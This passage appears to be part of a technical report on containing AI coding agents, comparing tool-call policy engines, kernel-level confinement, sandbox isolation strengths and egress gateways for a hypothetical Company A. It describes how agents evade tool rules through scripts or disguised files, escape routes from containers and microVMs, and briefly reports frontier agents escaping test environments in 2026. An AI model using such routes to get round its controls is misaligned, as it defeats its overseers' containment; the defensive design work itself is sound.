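MAC = Sign(K, Args ‖ Policy)

Here K is the caller's secret or private key, Args are the arguments, Policy is the identifier of the governing policy, and ‖ denotes concatenation. The receiving tool checks the signature and then the policy. It works out the permissions itself, allowing only what both the caller's policy and its own permit. If supplier B adopted the system, it could apply its own limits to A's agent even if someone had tampered with the checks at A.

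A valid signature, like an identity credential, does not show that a ticket's contents are harmless. But a rule in the policy language can require signed proof that an earlier step took place, so A could refuse to send a ticket until a separate tool had removed personal details from the text. A would also have to make sure that the agent submitted the cleaned version.

Rajagopalan and Rao report that the system stopped every attack in 174 test cases and blocked nothing legitimate. The cases are 18 variants of 11 attack patterns, repeated across agent frameworks, so they are less varied than 174 separate attacks would be. Checks on a local tool call took less than a millisecond, though an optional check by a language model added 150 to 500 milliseconds. The paper gives no figures for how many ordinary tasks agents completed under its policies. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, which sells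 products in this area, and Rao for ROOST.

The results also depend on the assumption that no adversary can bypass the enforcement points. By default, these points are libraries inside the agent's own process, an arrangement that Zou and colleagues criticised in Microsoft's toolkit. Rajagopalan and Rao consider the assumption reasonable where a company prevents changes to its agent frameworks.

### The kernel-first reply

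Supporters of kernel-first controls answer that a harness its users can reprogram is unreliable for enforcing guarantees, and that a rule on one tool does not cover the shell, as Li and colleagues found. Even if A's engine checks `open_ticket`, the agent could write a script that contacts B's service directly, and the engine would receive only a request to run a script. Moving the engine to a gateway outside the harness protects it from tampering, but Errico notes that a gateway does not cover shell commands, local files or direct web requests. OpenAI also warns that a shell with unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls.

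*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this weakness. The ActPlane system enforces rules in the Linux kernel and remembers earlier events, so it can stop an agent from committing code unless the tests have passed since the last edit. It labels processes and files, and passes the labels on when a process reads a file or starts another program. Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from real projects and built two compliant and three violating sequences of actions for each. In the violating sequences, the agent broke the rule through a direct tool call, a script, or a file that looked harmless.

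ActPlane detected 77 per cent of 114 violations, while three systems that worked at the tool call detected 34 to 40 per cent. The systems performed about equally on direct violations, but the tool-call systems caught almost none of those hidden in a harmless-looking file. Two-thirds of the violations used indirect routes, so the overall figures favour ActPlane more than a test of direct calls would. ActPlane slowed a replay of agent actions by 1.9 per cent with 32 rules loaded. It wrongly interfered with 18 of 76 compliant sequences, compared with 24 to 28 for the tool-call systems.

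The experiment supports the tool-call side in one respect. A generic refusal such as "Permission denied" stops an action but leaves the agent to guess at an alternative. When ActPlane returned only a generic refusal, the agent eventually complied in 27 of the 114 violation cases. When the message included the rule that applied and what to do instead, the agent complied in 86.

ActPlane does not inspect file contents, which 38 per cent of the policies in the projects studied would require. It could block all connections after the agent had read a customer's record, as ClawLess does, but it could not find the customer's name in a ticket. Kernel enforcement therefore answers the objection about indirect routes but does not solve the original problem.

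### Competing for the mandatory minimum

The two kinds of control work well together. OpenShell already makes its supervisor the agent's only route to the network, and a policy engine placed there could check the ticket as well. In AgentKernel, the decision on a tool call produces a list of permitted files and network addresses, which the kernel applies before the tool starts.

A standard has to choose between tool-call and kernel-level controls when it says which one every organisation must have. Errico treats kernel monitoring as a backstop because it cannot by itself make the decisions about context that AARM requires. Zheng and colleagues argue that enforcement has to happen in the operating system to cover every route an agent can take.

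Which controls should come first depends on what the agent can run. For A's coding agent, it has to be confinement, because the agent could use a shell and an open network to get around any rule on a named tool. A bank's assistant might have no shell, only a tool for looking up accounts and another for sending money. Kernel controls would do little to stop it from paying the wrong person, so default deny and limits on the payment tool would be a better minimum.

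### Whether organisations can share rules about meaning

A rule such as "do not send customer data to suppliers" is easy to agree on, but software cannot enforce it as written. A short rule can leave out much of the local detail that enforcement needs. Zheng and colleagues examined instruction files for coding agents in 64 popular software projects and found 1,127 policies that software could in principle check. Only 26 per cent stated all the commands and paths needed. Another 64 per cent depended on facts about the project, such as which command runs its tests, and the rest depended on the current task. Many of these policies are working habits rather than security rules, so the proportions may differ for a security standard.

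Language models can supply much of that detail cheaply. A coding agent turned all 607 policies that ActPlane could enforce into rules that compiled, for about three cents each. But a rule that compiles can still be wrong. In the 38-rule test, translations that were too narrow caused missed violations, and translations that were too broad caused 17 of the 18 wrongful interventions. Detection rose from 77 to 95 per cent after the translating agent received evidence of the missed violations and revised its rules once. A shared rule would therefore need local translation and testing.

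Differences between organisations are harder to resolve. A's tool might be called `open_ticket` and another company's `create_case`. A might label a fault report as customer data because it includes a customer's account number, while B treats everything in its ticket system as ordinary support material. Zou and colleagues would allow only what every applicable policy permits, but this works only if the policies use the same names for the same things. Zou and colleagues also leave open who should write an agent's limits and how to resolve conflicts between organisations. In Rajagopalan and Rao's system, a missing policy adds no restrictions, so a standard would also have to specify what happens when B has no rule for one of A's labels.

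Organisations could more easily agree on how an engine must behave. AARM requires a system to intercept an action before it runs, take account of the session, and keep a tamper-evident record. The system may allow, deny, modify or defer the action, or ask for stronger authorisation. A standard could add a short list of effects that every tool must declare, such as reading sensitive data, sending data outside, spending money or making an irreversible change.

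Such declarations can be wrong, and they go out of date. OpenAI warns that an update may add a write function to a connector that now only reads data, and advises companies to block new functions until someone has reviewed them. With common declarations, any company's engine could recognise that `open_ticket` sends text to an outsider. Detecting a customer's details in a particular ticket description would still depend on A's own labels and on how well A's checks can analyse the text.

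## Whether one kernel baseline can serve different systems and threats

Company A's coding agent can run a shell, so A has to confine it before rules on individual tools can achieve much. Other organisations could copy A's confinement only if it were strong enough for their threats and worked on their machines. Current products differ in both respects. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) lists 22 sandboxes for agents. Twelve give the agent its own kernel, seven share the host's kernel, and the other three use a language runtime or a mixture of methods. None of the sandboxes built into Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build gives the agent its own kernel.

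### What an attacker would have to defeat

An ordinary container is a group of processes with its own namespaces, resource limits and usually a seccomp filter. Every system call that the filter permits goes to the host's kernel. To take over the kernel, an attacker who controls the agent needs one exploitable flaw in the code that those calls reach. The kernel also enforces the namespaces and any Landlock rules, so the attacker can then remove them.

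gVisor, which ClawLess uses, is a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program between the container and the host. An attacker would normally have to take over gVisor first and then find a flaw in the part of the host's kernel that gVisor can still reach. Graphics processors weaken this protection. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* documentation, which covers gVisor on Google's Kubernetes service, says that programs using a GPU keep their protection against Linux kernel flaws but not against every flaw in NVIDIA's driver. Some applications do not work under gVisor at all.

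A microVM has its own complete Linux kernel. Prasakis assumes that a hostile agent already has full control inside the sandbox, so the guest's kernel does not count as a barrier. To get out, the agent has to exploit the hypervisor, the processor or the software that provides the virtual machine's devices. Firecracker, the open-source program behind AWS Lambda, emulates only five devices. Browserbase's *what is firecracker* contrasts this with a classic QEMU virtual machine, which imitates a whole PC, including its graphics card and keyboard controller. Fewer devices mean less code for an attacker to probe. Firecracker still depends on KVM, the part of the host's Linux kernel that runs virtual machines.

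In November 2026, AWS introduced Nitro Sandboxes for workloads on its rented machines, including those in its two container services, EKS and ECS. AWS says each workload gets "the boundary of a hardware-isolated virtual machine". Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security*, explains that a sandbox draws its processor time and memory from a rented machine but runs beside it, directly on AWS's Nitro hypervisor. An agent that broke out of its own kernel would therefore face the hypervisor, not the rented machine's Linux kernel. The hypervisor only divides up processors and memory, while AWS runs virtual networking and storage on separate computers in the same enclosure.

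*AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi) describes AWS's formal verification of the Nitro hypervisor. The hypervisor comes much closer than any general-purpose kernel to meeting Anderson's third requirement, that the mechanism be small enough to verify. Such a proof covers only the stated properties of the modelled code, so it does not rule out flaws in the processor or a policy that gives the agent too much access.

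| Method | What a hostile agent has to defeat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's Linux kernel, through the system calls that seccomp permits |
| gVisor | gVisor, then the host's kernel through a smaller set of calls |
| Firecracker microVM | Firecracker's five devices or KVM |
| Nitro Sandbox | The Nitro hypervisor or the systems that serve it |

The last row depends on AWS's design, and published accounts of it differ. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) calls the sandboxes Firecracker microVMs, while Vaughan-Nichols attributes the boundary to the Nitro hypervisor. If the sandboxes also use Firecracker, an assessor would have to consider its code too.

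### The cost of stronger isolation

Stronger isolation used to slow startup and take a lot of memory. Published figures suggest that these are no longer good reasons to avoid it, although few include enough detail to compare.

| Method | Start-up | Overhead | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker container, measured by Wang and Zheng | About 44 times as long as under Sandlock | Redis at about 76% of unrestricted speed | A trivial program and a database on a six-core workstation with 8 GB of memory |
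| Container, according to Browserbase | 50 ms | 5 MiB | None given |
| Full virtual machine, according to Browserbase | 5 seconds or more | 300 MiB or more | None given |
| Firecracker microVM | Under 125 ms | Under 5 MiB | Minimal guest; memory figure excludes the guest's own memory |
| AWS Lambda MicroVM | Under a second | No figure | Starts from a saved snapshot |
| Nitro Sandbox, according to AWS | No figure | "Near-native performance" | None given |

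InfoQ's *Container Apps Express Reaches GA on a Newly Generally Available Sandbox Layer* (2026) reports that Azure's microVMs start in under a second, but Azure achieves this by using a pool of machines it has already started. Company A could accept any of the microVM start-up times because its agent starts only once per task.

Restrictions on what each service can run matter more. According to InfoQ, Nitro Sandboxes cannot use a GPU directly, a machine can hold at most five of them per virtual processor, and they get half the compute on machines whose processor cores each run two threads. AWS does not charge extra for the feature, but a build that keeps the processor busy might need twice the capacity on those machines.

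InfoQ's *AWS Launches Lambda MicroVMs for Isolated Agent and User Code Execution* (2026) reports that Lambda MicroVMs also launched only on ARM processors and preserve their state for up to eight hours. If A's tests included a program compiled for Intel processors, the agent would need emulation to run it there. Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox* shows a microVM setting that turns on nested virtualisation, which runs one virtual machine inside another. Not every rented machine supports this. Requiring a microVM for every agent would exclude some of these workloads, including agents that need a GPU on Nitro.

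### SideKernel's strong boundary and loose policy

Prasakis built SideKernel to make microVMs easy to use for people who run coding agents on a Mac. In an informal survey of 80 people, 68 used coding agents, but only 26 of those ran them in a sandbox. Another 35 had never used one, and 60 per cent of that group had never considered it. A third of the sample worked in security, so sandbox use among developers in general may be lower.

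When a developer starts SideKernel from a project folder, it launches a microVM with a small Linux kernel and shares the folder with the microVM. A separate program on the Mac adds Claude Code's credentials to outgoing requests, so the agent can use them without reading them. Prasakis, who wrote SideKernel, chose and ran 23 tests of convenience features, such as sharing files and keeping installed packages. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and three other products passed 12. The tests did not measure resistance to attack.

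SideKernel provides a strong barrier but only coarse rules. It can block all outside traffic except to Claude's service, but it cannot yet allow a list of chosen destinations, so Company A would have to either leave the network open or block the package registry. The agent can also read, change or delete anything in the shared folder, so the microVM would not protect production passwords that A had left there. SideKernel would protect A better than an ordinary container against a flaw in the host's kernel, but OpenShell's list of allowed destinations would do more to stop source code from reaching an unapproved website.

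### How strong the minimum should be

In 2026, frontier agents got out of their test environments. NIST, the NSA and CISA now advise organisations to assume that agents will often find misconfigurations and vulnerabilities.

A misconfiguration can defeat any of the four methods. A hypervisor, for example, will still allow access that someone granted by mistake. A minimum standard should therefore require an organisation to test each configuration, such as by using a marked file, before relying on it and again after changing the kernel, sandbox or policy. To address vulnerabilities, the standard should also set a deadline for installing security updates and require a second barrier in case the first fails.

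Supporters of shared kernels can point out that Landlock and seccomp are free, fast and already present on many machines. In Prasakis's survey, most people who used agents ran them without a sandbox. A modest restriction that they leave on would help them more than a microVM that they never install. Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs, but says that comparing a microVM with kernel rules such as those on macOS requires a stated threat model.

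Supporters of separate kernels have the better argument where an escape would give the agent access to something it didn't already have. Suppose A runs its agent in a container on a rented machine that holds only the project, and destroys the machine after each repair. If the agent escapes the container, it gains little beyond the source code it could already read. On an engineer's laptop, the same escape could expose saved passwords and private messages. On a server that runs agents for several customers, it could expose all their data.

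A standard could take account of this without naming a technology. At the higher risk levels, it could let an agent share a kernel only with data and programs its policy already allows it to reach. Company A could comply with an ordinary container on a dedicated virtual machine, if the supervisor and its credentials were elsewhere. A cloud provider could comply with one microVM per customer. For lower-risk work, the standard could accept a shared kernel with tested file rules and promptly applied updates.

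### One file rule on three operating systems

Company A's file rule lets the agent change the project and temporary files, read the system's programs and settings, and open nothing else. On Linux, Landlock enforces it. macOS has no Landlock, but it has a kernel-enforced sandbox called Seatbelt. The core of a Seatbelt profile for the same rule would look like this:

```
(version 1)
(deny default)
(allow process-fork process-exec)
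(allow file-read*
  (subpath "/usr")
  (subpath "/System")
  (subpath "/private/etc"))
(allow file-read* file-write*
  (subpath "/Users/dev/project")
  (subpath "/private/tmp"))
```

A working profile would need more permissions, for example to contact system services. Even this short version uses different paths from the Linux policy, because `/etc` and `/tmp` on a Mac are links to directories under `/private`, and the profile has to name the real location. Apple has also deprecated `sandbox-exec`, the command that applies such a profile, so a standard that prescribed it would depend on a tool that Apple advises developers not to use.

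Windows offers AppContainer, which gives a program a restricted identity of its own. A would create an identity for the agent and grant it access to the project folder with a command such as:

```
icacls C:\work\project /grant "*AGENT-SID:(OI)(CI)M"
```

Here `AGENT-SID` stands for the identity's number, `M` permits changes, and the other letters extend the permission to everything inside the folder. The agent can open a file only if both the engineer's account and the AppContainer identity have permission. It can normally read Windows's own program files, and it gets a separate temporary folder. The folder permission stays in place until someone removes it, whereas a Landlock rule disappears when the process ends.

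An auditor would therefore have to examine a ruleset on Linux, a profile on macOS and folder permissions on Windows, but the marked-file test would be the same on all three. System call filters are harder to carry over, because neither macOS nor Windows gives developers a documented, general-purpose equivalent of seccomp.

Even on Linux, the same policy can have different effects. Landlock has acquired its features gradually:

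| Linux version | Landlock can control | Effect for Company A |
|---|---|---|
| 5.13 | Reading, writing and creating files | A can protect its password file, but tools cannot move files between directories |
| 5.19 | Moves and links between directories | A can permit build tools to make such moves |
| 6.2 | Truncation | The agent cannot empty a file that it may not change |
| 6.7 | TCP ports | A can block outgoing web connections |
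| 6.12 | Signals and some local sockets | The agent cannot send a stop signal to programs outside the sandbox |
| 7.2 | UDP ports | A can restrict name lookups that go directly to the network |

Debian 12 shipped with Linux 6.1, so its standard kernel does not meet OpenShell's minimum. Ubuntu 24.04 shipped with 6.8, which is recent enough for OpenShell but not for Sandlock. Vendors sometimes add newer features to older kernels, so the version number does not reliably show which features a kernel has. A standard should name the features it requires and have the launcher check the running kernel for them.

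Organisations can avoid much of this variation by including a kernel in the sandbox. SideKernel uses one specific build of Linux and checks its cryptographic hash, so every Mac runs the agent on the same kernel. InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) describes a similar approach that lets developers move an agent from a laptop to Docker's servers without changing its environment. Company A could then use one Linux policy on all its machines, as long as the supplied kernel included Landlock. The host would still need its own rule about which folders to share. This approach would not suit a team that builds iPhone applications, because Apple's development tools run only on macOS.

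### Kubernetes Pod Security Standards as a precedent

The Kubernetes Pod Security Standards, which many organisations share, already include kernel settings. They define three security levels for pods, the groups of containers that Kubernetes starts and stops together.

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Privileged | None |
| Baseline | No privileged containers, no use of the host's process or network namespaces, no host directories, only a published list of capabilities, and no explicit disabling of seccomp |
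| Restricted | All of Baseline, plus an account other than root, no gaining of new privileges, removal of all capabilities except an optional one for low-numbered ports, and an active seccomp profile |

The Restricted level resembles the clauses on accounts and system calls in a kernel-first baseline, but it does not specify which files an agent needs or which destinations the agent may contact. Company A could mount its production passwords in a Restricted pod as a Kubernetes secret, and an agent with permission to read the file could read them without violating the standard.

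Since version 1.25, Kubernetes has exempted Windows pods from the Restricted rules on new privileges, capabilities and seccomp, because those are Linux features. The exemption lets Windows users adopt the standard, but it also means that two pods can carry the Restricted label when only one has a system call filter. An outsider who sees only the label cannot tell which protections apply. A standard for agents should therefore include the platform in the profile name, such as "Production, Linux".

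The Kubernetes documentation recommends no single security level for pods that run in gVisor or a microVM, because the protection depends on the sandboxing method and limits on privileges matter less when a workload has its own kernel. Agents increasingly run in sandboxes of this kind.

An earlier mechanism, PodSecurityPolicy, let administrators write their own policies. The Kubernetes developers deprecated it in 2021 and removed it in 2022. The policy that applied to a pod depended on the permissions of the user or program that created it, so administrators struggled to tell which policy was in effect. They also could not test a policy with warnings before enforcing it. The replacement offers only the three fixed levels. An administrator assigns a level to part of a cluster, can tie it to a specific version of the standards, and can begin with warnings. Organisations that need finer rules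 use a separate policy tool. For agents, this experience favours a few fixed profiles with a trial mode over a policy language that every organisation must learn.

### Default seccomp profiles

Container runtimes already come with a default list of permitted system calls. Docker's default profile blocks around 44 of more than 300 calls, according to its documentation. In an ordinary container, the profile stops programs from mounting file systems, loading kernel modules and restarting the machine, among other things. Most applications run under it unchanged, so it is a good starting point for a common minimum.

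The Restricted level accepts the container runtime's default profile, but that profile varies between runtimes and versions. In 2024, for example, Docker stopped allowing io_uring, a fast interface for file and network operations, because attackers had repeatedly found exploitable flaws in it. Two companies that both wrote "runtime default" could have had different protection that year. At the Baseline level, a pod may leave the setting blank, and Kubernetes then applies no filter unless an administrator has switched on a default for the machine.

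A standard for agents would need to publish its own versioned list and specify when a company must move to the next version. It would also need separate entries for Intel and ARM processors, which number system calls differently and do not have exactly the same set.

### What the OpenSandbox protocol fixes

OpenSandbox is an open-source platform that gives agents one way to request and use sandboxes from different suppliers. It joined the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent software, in October 2026. The foundation's *The Sandbox as an Agent Primitive* (2026) describes a lifecycle interface, which creates, pauses, copies and deletes sandboxes, and an execution interface, which runs commands and handles files inside them.

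Suppose A's agent uses OpenSandbox to repair the failing test. A's software requests a sandbox, and the OpenSandbox server creates either a Docker container or a Kubernetes workload. A small program inside the sandbox, `execd`, receives the agent's commands, downloads the project, runs the tests and returns the results. The server deletes the sandbox when the work is finished or the sandbox's time runs out. The agent sends the same commands whether the sandbox runs on Docker or Kubernetes.

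The protocol standardises these requests but not the strength of the sandbox. The Foundation says each runtime can implement the interface differently. Prasakis classifies OpenSandbox's default configuration as a container that shares the host's kernel, with a microVM as an option. Two companies could therefore run identical agent software through OpenSandbox and have very different protection against a sandbox escape.

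Other common interfaces leave the same choice open. AWS Labs' *agent sandbox*, a design for running agents on EKS, can place the same request in a standard tier or a gVisor tier. On Google's service, an administrator chooses gVisor or a microVM with one setting. Users select Nitro Sandboxes by naming a runtime class in the pod's configuration. In Kubernetes generally, though, administrators decide what such a name refers to, so a name like "secure" would not guarantee the same isolation at different companies.

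OpenSandbox could still make a stronger minimum easier to adopt, since A could move from a container to a microVM without rewriting its agent. Its developers could turn the interface into a security standard by adding a required field for the minimum isolation, such as "separate kernel". The server would refuse any request whose minimum it could not meet, and otherwise report which isolation method it had used.

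### Common clauses and platform profiles

Most clauses of the kernel-first baseline could have the same wording everywhere, as long as they describe a result. The settings that achieve that result need a profile for each platform.

| Subject | Wording that could be common | What a platform profile would specify |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The harness, its tools and everything they start are confined before the agent runs | How the launcher applies the restrictions |
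| Files | The agent can open only what the policy lists | Paths, and Landlock, Seatbelt or AppContainer settings |
| Privileges | The agent has no administrator rights and cannot gain them | Account types and, on Linux, capabilities |
| System calls | The agent cannot load kernel code or inspect programs outside the sandbox | A versioned seccomp list on Linux, and other restrictions on macOS and Windows |
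| Network | All traffic goes through a supervisor that the agent cannot bypass | How the system blocks direct connections |
| Resources | Memory, processor time and the number of processes have limits | Control groups on Linux, job objects on Windows, or limits on a whole virtual machine |
| Missing features | The agent does not start without a required control | The required features and how to check for them |
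| Changes | Neither the agent nor its team can weaken the minimum | Who can change the settings |
| Disclosure | The organisation states what the controls cover and leave out | The isolation method, version and known exceptions |

The response to a failed supervisor and the required strength of isolation should depend on the agent's risk level, not its operating system.

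## Whether organisations can share egress rules

Organisations could agree that all of an agent's traffic must go through a supervisor, but they would still have to decide which destinations the supervisor allows. Egress rules are harder to share than file rules. Company A's file rule would suit almost any coding agent, and only A can move the files it names. The right destinations for an agent depend on its task, and other companies run those destinations and can change them without telling A.

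*Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for agents in healthcare, gives each type of agent its own list of allowed destinations. Research and development agents may contact a code host and a project tracker, operations agents may contact two messaging services, and security agents may contact the organisation's own machines. The only destination on all three lists is Anthropic's model service.

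The same host can need different rules for different tasks. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes training environments in which a model learns to repair software. The public registry for the Go programming language also serves later versions of the same projects, which may already contain the repair. Finding a finished repair there would help Company A's agent, but in training it would reveal the answer. The host name is the same in both cases, so a rule based on the name alone cannot distinguish them.

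### Address, name and request

The simplest egress rules use the IP address and port in each packet, which a kernel or an ordinary firewall can read. *AgentBouncer* (2026) points out that installing a package and sending stolen data to an attacker both appear at this level as a connection to some address on port 443. Large services also change their addresses often, and hosting companies put many customers behind the same one. A rule that permits a package registry's current address may block the registry once that address changes, or permit an unrelated website on the same servers. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) considers address rules insufficient for controlling access from Kubernetes to outside services and requires rules that use names. Address rules are still useful for forcing traffic through a gateway, and *AgentBouncer* allows direct connections only to the local machine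 and to its proxy.

Egress rules based on domain names keep working when a service's address changes. However, as Richardson and Pan (2025) explain in *Operational Considerations for Use of DNS in Internet of Things (IoT) Devices*, packet headers contain no domain name, so the firewall must look up each permitted name and allow the addresses it receives. The agent may look up the same name and receive different addresses, because large services vary their answers by place and time. Richardson and Pan therefore recommend that both use the same lookup server. If a program instead sends encrypted lookups to an outside server, the firewall cannot see the addresses the program receives.

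A firewall can also read the server name that a program sends when it opens an encrypted connection. Programs have traditionally sent this name unencrypted so that a server with many websites can choose the right certificate. A newer extension, Encrypted Client Hello, hides it and leaves only the hosting company's general name visible. A proxy avoids part of this problem because programs must request each destination from it by name. The proxy in *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), a design for testing coding agents, also rejects an allowed name if it leads to an internal address or if the encrypted connection names a different host. A proxy that relies on the second check would have to refuse connections that hide the server name.

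An egress rule that allows a hostname allows access to everything served under it. Some storage providers publish every customer's files under one hostname, so a rule that permits downloads from one customer also permits downloads from all the others.

To narrow access further, a gateway has to examine each web request. A request contains a method, such as GET for reading or POST for submitting, and a path that identifies the resource requested. Both are encrypted, so the gateway accepts the agent's connection itself, decrypts and checks the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the destination. The agent's programs accept this only if they trust certificates that the gateway issues. OpenShell creates a new certificate authority for each sandbox and adds it to the list that programs there trust.

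Decryption fails where a service requires the caller's own certificate. NVIDIA advises operators to turn decryption off for such services, which also turns off the request checks. If supplier B required a certificate on the connection, A's gateway could no longer inspect the agent's requests. This is another reason for B to accept signed messages instead.

### An egress policy for Company A

OpenShell's policy format can express all three kinds of limit. Company A could add this network section to its file and process rules:

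```yaml
network_policies:

  # Any company that installs Python packages could reuse this block
  package_registry:
    name: package-registry
    endpoints:
      - host: pypi.org
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow: {method: GET, path: "/simple/**"}
      - host: files.pythonhosted.org
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
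        rules:
          - allow: {method: GET, path: "/packages/**"}
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/pip

  # The code host's other customers could reuse the unmarked lines
  code_host:
    name: code-host
    endpoints:
      - host: code-host.example
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow:
              method: GET
              path: "/company-a/project.git/info/refs*"       # A only
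          - allow:
              method: POST
              path: "/company-a/project.git/git-receive-pack" # A only
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/git

  # Supplier B's other customers could reuse the unmarked lines
  supplier_b_tickets:
    name: supplier-b-tickets
    endpoints:
      - host: tickets.supplier-b.example
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
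        rules:
          - allow: {method: POST, path: "/api/tickets"}
    binaries:
      - path: /opt/company-a/bin/open-ticket                  # A only
```

The agent can download packages but not publish them. It can push to one project, and it can open tickets but not read, change or delete existing ones. `protocol: rest` makes the supervisor inspect each request. `enforcement: enforce` makes it block violations, while `audit` only logs them. An earlier edition of NVIDIA's guidance gives `audit` as the default, so two companies could write the same rules and only one would block anything. NVIDIA recommends starting in `audit` mode to find mistakes, then switching to `enforce`.

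The `binaries` lines restrict which programs may use each destination. According to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, the program and the destination must both match entries in the same block, so `pip` cannot contact the code host even though `git` can.

Only three lines are specific to Company A, but only A could decide that this task needed the code host and B's ticket system. The gateway also cannot enforce some limits. For example, these rules cannot stop the agent from pushing to the main branch, because a push names the branch in git's own format inside the request. A would have to protect that branch at the code host.

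### How a gateway adds credentials

The code host requires a credential for a push, and supplier B requires one for a ticket. *Caging the Agents* reports an audit that found 12 API keys in a shell start-up file. Its remedy is to keep the keys in a separate container that the agent cannot access and that adds them to requests.

A gateway that decrypts requests can do the same for A's push:

1. A stores the code host's token in OpenShell's management service, which passes it to the supervisor.
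2. The sandbox receives a placeholder, a meaningless string that `git` uses as if it were the token.
3. When `git` sends its request, the supervisor decrypts it and checks the program, host, method and path.
4. If the policy allows the request, the supervisor replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request to the code host.

Anyone who stole the placeholder could not use it to log in elsewhere, but it still reveals that a credential exists. OpenShell's developers therefore proposed having the supervisor add the credential directly to a request header or web address, which also requires decryption.

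The agent can still use the credential for anything the gateway lets through. The relay in *Who Grades the Agent?* adds the model provider's key but by default forwards only requests for model responses. Otherwise, an agent could use the same key for the provider's file storage, where one run might leave material for another, or for its hosted web search, whose traffic would bypass the organisation's proxy. A should likewise request a token that works for only one project, so that a mistake in the path rules does not give the agent access to other projects.

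### OpenShell's approval procedure

Company A cannot foresee every request its agent will need to make. Suppose the agent has opened ticket 4812 and B's support team asks for the test log. The agent tries to attach the log, but the policy only allows it to open new tickets. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes a procedure for handling such cases, but operators have to switch it on.

The supervisor refuses the request and returns a structured message instead of a bare error. In A's case it might contain:

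```json
{
  "layer": "l7",
  "host": "tickets.supplier-b.example",
  "port": 443,
  "binary": "/opt/company-a/bin/open-ticket",
  "method": "PUT",
  "path": "/api/tickets/4812/attachments/test-log",
  "rule_missing": true,
  "next_steps": "Submit a proposal to http://policy.local/v1/proposals"
}
```

The agent then reads instructions that OpenShell placed in the sandbox, looks up the current policy, and drafts a rule. NVIDIA advises the agent to request one method and the narrowest safe path, here PUT on the attachments of ticket 4812. The agent submits the rule to a local address with a short explanation. A developer reviews the proposal from outside the sandbox and approves or rejects it. If the developer rejects it with the reason "limit this to the test log", the agent receives that reason and can submit a narrower rule. After approval, the supervisor loads the new policy without restarting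 the sandbox, and the agent retries the original request once.

OpenShell later added automatic checks. An OpenShell developer, zredlined (2026), in *feat(policy): add agentic approval loop*, explains that a program called a prover compares the policy before and after the proposed change. It looks for four kinds of new authority:

| Finding | What the proposed rule would add |
|---|---|
| `link_local_reach` | Access to the address ranges where cloud platforms provide information about a machine, including credentials |
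| `l7_bypass_credentialed` | Access to a host for which the sandbox has a credential, by a program whose traffic the supervisor cannot inspect |
| `credential_reach_expansion` | Access with a credential to a host and port that the program could not reach before |
| `capability_expansion` | A new method on a host that the program already reaches with a credential |

The attachment rule would produce a `capability_expansion` finding, because the ticket program already uses B's service with a credential but could not send it PUT requests before. By default, a person reviews every proposal, whatever the prover finds. If an operator selects automatic mode, OpenShell takes about a second to approve a proposal with no findings and sends the rest to a reviewer. According to Red Hat's *Beyond container boundaries*, OpenShell records every automatic approval in the security log.

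In zredlined's demonstration, an agent asked to read a public file and then to write a file to GitHub. OpenShell approved the first request automatically and held the second until a script, standing in for a human reviewer, approved it. The run took about 73 seconds and showed that the procedure works from start to finish. It did not test how carefully busy developers would review such requests.

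### What the four checks leave to judgement

The prover determines whether a new policy grants any of the four kinds of authority that the old one did not. It ignores the agent's explanation, so text injected there cannot change the result. OpenShell's design notes leave reviewers to judge how serious each finding is, because submitting data to GitHub may be routine for one task and suspicious for another.

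The checks mainly concern credentials, so they miss risks that don't involve one. For example, if the agent asks to read B's manual at a new host that needs no login, the 2026 version in automatic mode approves the request without review, although nobody has confirmed that the host belongs to B or considered what the agent might send there. That version also treats a read-only token like one that can write. OpenShell's developers were still studying how to detect a proposal that is much broader than the refused request, such as one that covers every path on a host when the agent needed only one.

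OpenAI's Codex instead has a second agent read a shortened transcript and the exact request, then decide whether the action should run. This agent can consider whether B's manual is relevant to the task, which OpenShell's prover cannot. But it is a language model, so its decisions offer no guarantee. A standard could combine the two methods by requiring human review of any finding from the prover and leaving other requests to a reviewing agent. The standard should also treat every new outside destination as a finding, at least for agents that handle private data.

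### Allowed services and the gateway itself

An agent can still send data, such as the source code in A's ticket, to an approved destination, and a gateway that checks only methods and paths cannot prevent this. Pirch and colleagues describe a similar problem with messaging services, where trusted and hostile recipients share a host, and suggest restricting which accounts an agent may contact. They found that only some agents had even basic network filtering.

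The gateway holds credentials and can read decrypted traffic, so an attacker who took it over would gain more than one who took over a single sandbox. In case this happens, *Who Grades the Agent?* uses separate firewall rules to block the relay and proxy from reaching the host machine and private networks. Company A would also have to install gateway updates promptly, review refused requests and remove permissions its agent no longer needs.

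*Avalon-M1* removes some permissions automatically. A sandbox can have broad access while it installs software, then switch to a narrower policy before the agent's first command. The switch is complete only when the gateway has closed every connection opened under the earlier policy. If A installed all the packages for a repair in advance, it could remove the registry from the agent's policy.

### Manufacturer usage descriptions as a precedent

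The IETF already has a proposed standard for sharing egress rules. *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification* (Lear, Droms and Romascanu, 2019), also known as RFC 8520 or MUD, describes how the maker of a connected device, such as a camera or thermostat, can publish the connections that the device needs.

*FIDEM* (Lotto, Sciancalepore and colleagues, 2026) describes how a network applies a file in which a manufacturer lists the connections its device may make. When the device joins the network, it announces a web address, which the router passes to a controller. The controller downloads the file, verifies its signature and converts it into firewall rules. The network then treats any connection the file omits as unauthorised.

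MUD handles local differences with placeholders. A manufacturer can write `my-controller` for the machine that manages the device, and each customer's network supplies the actual address. A shared policy for agents could use `my-repository` in the same way, and each company would fill in its own project.

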